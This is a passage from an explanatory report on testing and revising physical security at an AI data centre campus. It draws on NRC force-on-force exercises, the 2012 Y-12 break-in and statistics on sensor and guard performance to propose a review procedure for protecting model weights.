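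|---|---|---|
| Path analysis | Routes on which guards would arrive too late | Routes nobody drew, and guards who ignore alarms |
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in plans and confusion over who decides | Real timings and broken equipment |
| Sensor and barrier tests | Actual detection rates and delays | What people do after the alarm |
| Red team | Bad habits, and staff who are easy to deceive | Performance against an armed assault |
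| Force-on-force exercise | Whether guards can defeat the attackers in the design-basis threat (DBT) | Inattention on an ordinary night, and attacks outside the DBT |

### From drawings to red teams

Path analysis, which produced the campus's interruption figures, takes little work to repeat, so the architects should run it again whenever the drawings change. Even moving a door to make room for a coolant pipe could give intruders a quicker route.

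In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an attack using a plan or model of the site. The police and the defence ministry should take part, since the campus's DBT relies on both. A police commander might mention that on weekend nights the nearest free car is 20 minutes away, which would make the 720-second figure wrong. But participants tend to describe the official procedure, and may act differently in a real attack in the middle of the night.

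Equipment tests need more repetitions than owners might expect. The campus's calculations assume that the sensor on the hall door detects 90% of intruders. Ten alarms from ten approaches by an installer would not confirm this, because a sensor that detects only 75% would pass the same test about once in 18 tries. To be 95% confident that the sensor detects at least 90% of intruders, the owner needs 29 alarms from 29 attempts. Testers should also vary their speed and posture, as real intruders will.

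Barriers are harder to test because a proper test destroys them. The builders can make a spare panel of the proposed plant enclosure, and a team with power tools can time how long they take to get through it. That time applies to one team on one panel, so the owner should allow a margin for attackers with better tools and for worse workmanship in the finished enclosure.

Red teams are testers who try to get past security as an attacker would, usually without warning the staff. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers may have known more about the checkpoints than most attackers do, so the failure rate against real attackers could be lower. Even so, a tabletop exercise probably would not have revealed so many failures.

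Surprise tests also carry some risk. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers inside a courthouse, although the state's court administration had hired them. At a site with armed guards, someone could get shot. The campus's red team should be unarmed, and one supervisor on duty should know about the test and be able to stop it.

### Force-on-force exercises

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at US reactors with mock attacks. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how it ran them in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site and held tabletop drills on a model of it. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

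A mock attack force then tried to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulated bullets and explosives. The plant needed two guard forces, one to take part in the exercise and one to keep protecting the site.

The idea of a target set would be useful at the campus. With only one substation there, a saboteur could stop both halls by disabling it, so the target set is one. If the owner builds four cooling blocks and needs three, an attacker has to disable two to reduce the computing. Mock attackers would quickly find out whether the second block is harder to reach than the first.

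Of the 33 exercises in 2025, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards protect the target set as a whole but lose part of it. Organisers cancelled two more exercises because of bad weather, although a real attacker might choose to attack in such conditions.

The older results were much worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed, even though owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. Lyman, who campaigns for stricter nuclear security at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that 5–10% of plants have failed each year since the programme's reform. Much of the improvement is probably real, because the old tests were easier. In a 2003 review, GAO found that plants had faced them only about once every eight years, often with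 extra guards on duty, and against mock terrorists who weren't trained in how terrorists operate.

Winning every one of a few exercises is only weak evidence that the guards would win a real attack. A guard force that wins 80% of its fights has a 64% chance of winning two exercises in a row. To be 95% confident that the guards would win at least 95% of the time, the owner would need 59 straight wins, which would take almost 90 years at two exercises every three years. Exercises are much better at finding particular weaknesses than at measuring how secure a site is.

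Some of the artificiality is unavoidable. The NRC warns plants in advance, partly for safety and partly to let them organise the two guard forces, which means the players are alert from the start. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper, adds that time-outs and simulations can distort the outcome. The staff planned to stop live tests of tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through small unguarded openings, and to assess them in other inspections. They also planned to limit how many of the DBT's features a single scenario could combine, using a scoring method the industry was developing. Both changes would make exercises fairer to the guards but leave more of the DBT untested.

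### Who should run the test

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners kept the number of exercises at one per inspection (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). The staff had recommended two because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow kind of attack. The NRC plans eventually to watch one exercise that the owner conducts. Inspectors will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective".

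Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that owners know their plants best and can make scenarios more realistic, and that both sides learn more when nobody is worrying about who won. The NRC will still choose the target. Lyman objects that owners will have too many chances to bias the exercise in their favour, and calls the NRC's plan to watch owner-run exercises legally dubious. US law requires the NRC to conduct evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least every three years, and to limit conflicts of interest. It is debatable whether watching an owner's exercise meets those requirements.

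The campus owner could ask its technicians to suggest test scenarios, since they know which doors stick and which alarms people ignore. An outside team could then choose among the scenarios and report directly to the board. The report should state plainly whether the mock attackers reached the target, so that the board can compare results from year to year.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons, planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through three fences and defaced the outside of the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The US Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, gives the official account in *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12*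 (2012).

The sensors worked, and guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another broke the rules by checking the area with a movable camera, and missed the intruders even though they were in the picture. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months. When guards heard hammering on the wall, they assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive stayed in his car to take a phone call and said he noticed the intruders only when they walked up to surrender.

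Similar behaviour would greatly reduce the campus's chance of interrupting an intruder on the way to the racks, even with the same sensors, walls and doors. The figure of 0.995 assumes that guards set out at every alarm. If they dismissed 80% of alarms as false, independently each time, it would fall to about 0.39. If they also took two minutes longer to arrive, it would fall to 0.26.

The inquiry traced the failure to ordinary management problems. Y-12 didn't classify cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. Technicians testing the equipment checked only that a signal was arriving, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the intruders before they reached the building. Managers covered such gaps with compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded. One federal official admitted these measures could become permanent.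 A senior official thought their overuse, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out the faults' combined effect. On the campus, losing either door sensor would reduce the interruption figure from 0.995 to 0.95, which a busy manager might tolerate for a week, but losing both would reduce it to 0.5.

One company ran Y-12's cameras and alarms and another employed the guards, which made it harder to set common priorities. According to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, the inspector general also found that the site had spent over $50 million on upgrades without a comprehensive way to integrate its security systems. More equipment would probably not have fixed these problems. The inquiry suggested that a barrier cancelled during construction might have delayed or even stopped the activists,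 but delaying intruders only helps if guards respond in time.

Y-12's good reputation rested largely on its contractors' self-assessments, which federal managers passed on in quarterly reports. An outside assessment two months before the break-in had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, for which the finding was true.

A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol car, and officials had to rewrite the test. The contractor had sent the questions and answers to many employees, including security officers. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that investigators from the DOE Office of Inspector General found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, but doubted the witnesses who denied intending to. The office's *Special Report* notes that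 the email sending out the test asked for comments and gave no specific instructions to keep it secret. Because a test can leak without anyone intending it, the campus's testers should keep their scenarios off the site's own email.

### Buildings change more slowly than attacks

The NRC's response to the September 2001 attacks shows how much faster an owner can change staffing than buildings. According to GAO's 2003 review, the NRC advised plants within four weeks of the attacks to consider hiring more guards. In February 2002 it required extra measures, with a deadline at the end of August. The deadline for meeting the new DBT, which could mean building new barriers, came more than two years after that. The NRC also suspended its routine inspections and exercises to concentrate on the new measures, so plants had less independent testing while they were changing the most.

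A data centre may stand for decades, while attackers can change weapons within months, as Iran apparently did in the Gulf. Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers who want SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029 have to start now, because the features that take longest to implement cannot be retrofitted at short notice. Developers should approach chip makers early and include shielding in the original construction wherever practicable. They must also build the organisation needed to vet staff to the highest level.

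The argument is strongest for layout, shielding and chips, and weakest for guards and procedures, which an owner can change in weeks. The date is less certain because it depends partly on AI companies' forecasts of when their models will automate research, which could be too early or too late.

Preparing for the forecast can be worthwhile even if the owner doesn't believe it. Suppose leaving room for shielding costs $40 million now. If the owner later needs shielding, the preparation saves $100 million in building work and avoids leaving one hall idle for 90 days, which would cost another $315 million. The preparation pays for itself if the chance of needing the shielding is above about 10%. These building costs are invented, but most of the saving comes from avoiding the idle hall, and that would probably be true of a real site.

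The Security Industry Association recommends modular designs that can take additional security controls. For the campus, the owner might ask the architects and lawyers for the following:

| Build in early | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Columns and foundations that can carry 1,440 tonnes more | A 30 cm concrete roof over 2,000 square metres of control, switchgear and network rooms |
| An option to buy 14 hectares around the site | A stand-off strip 120 m wide instead of 60 m |
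| Spare conduit, sealed and alarmed while empty | New sensors and filtered power lines without fresh holes in the secure enclosure |
| Empty plots for a second substation and a fourth cooling block | Duplicate plant without closing a hall |
| Switchgear that can separate the two halls' power feeds | One hall running while the other is under repair or attack |
| Contracts that let the owner change searches, vetting and escorts at 30 days' notice | New controls without renegotiating with every supplier |

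Land, space and structural margin held in reserve tend to be used for other purposes. An operations manager with customers waiting will see an empty plot as room for more racks, which may bring in more revenue. The board should therefore have to approve any such use.

### A revision procedure for the example campus

The board already reviews the DBT every 12 months and within 30 days of an attack on any data centre in the region, but those reviews don't cover what the night shift should do when a sensor breaks. According to GAO, NRC threat staff normally report to the commissioners twice a year and pass on important changes immediately. The campus's security staff could do the same for the board. The events below would start a review between the annual ones.

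| Event | Interim measure | Board decides within |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a data centre in the region, or a new kind of attack on one anywhere | Same day: keep staff away from the outdoor plant where possible and send a fresh checkpoint off site | 30 days |
| The police or defence ministry can't provide the help they agreed to | 24 hours: more guards on each shift | 14 days |
| Testers reach the racks or leave with a marked drive | Same day: a second guard at every hall exit | 14 days, with a repeat test within 60 |
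| Faults reduce the interruption figure for any route to the racks below 0.9 | One hour: a guard at each gap; repairs start within 24 hours | 14 days, if the fault remains |
| A drive is missing, or somebody finds an altered part | Immediately: no drives leave, and suspects lose access | 7 days |
| The developer wants to bring in a more capable model | No transfer | Before the transfer |

The site security manager can order any interim measure without permission, even if it stops a training run. The operations manager can appeal to the board but can't cancel the order. Each measure expires after 30 days unless the board renews it in writing and sets a date for the permanent repair. This limit is meant to keep a temporary measure, such as posting a guard beside a broken camera, from becoming part of the design, as happened at Y-12.

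The board should also decide in advance when the campus must stop holding its most valuable models. A sensible rule would have three triggers: the interruption figure for any route to the racks stays below 0.9 for 72 hours despite the extra guards, testers remove a marked drive in two exercises running, or the counter-intelligence service warns of an attacker above OC3. Any of these would require the security manager to withdraw the decryption keys within 24 hours and erase the unencrypted weights from the racks. Encrypted copies already exist elsewhere, so nothing has to leave by road. Otherwise, a thief might cause an alarm just to get the weights into a van.

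Such a pause could cost up to $7 million a day, though the halls could do less sensitive work in the meantime. Managers will therefore find reasons to put it off another day, and a written rule makes this harder. As a precedent, officials temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 after the break-in and gave the main contractor 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). The models could return once the permanent repair was in place and an outside team had tested it.

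### When a review has become routine

According to GAO's 2003 review, none of the 104 US reactors reported a security problem in its quarterly self-assessments for 2001, 2002 or the first half of 2003. If each of these 1,040 reports had carried an independent 1% chance of revealing a problem, the probability that none would reveal one would have been about 1 in 35,000. This is partly because owners had to report only the most serious problems. But NRC inspectors recorded 72 lesser violations in 2000 and 2001, including a guard who slept on duty for over half an hour at a plant that kept its satisfactory rating.

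The campus's board should be suspicious if its reviews never change anything, if the same temporary measures appear year after year, if staff close findings without a repeat test, or if paperwork matches the plan exactly. A 2005 inspection at the Oak Ridge reservation, which includes Y-12, found that managers had reported planned training hours as actual ones, while guards spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than the plan required.

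The board can also test the reviewers. Suppose the security manager secretly plants ten harmless faults, such as an unplugged camera and an out-of-date pass, and posts a trusted guard wherever one creates a real gap. If the reviewers find six of the ten, along with 12 genuine faults, they are probably finding about 60% of the faults, and roughly eight genuine ones remain. The number remaining is likely to be higher than this estimate, because people tend to plant faults that are easy to find. If the reviewers find none of the ten, the board should replace them before relying on anything else in their report.
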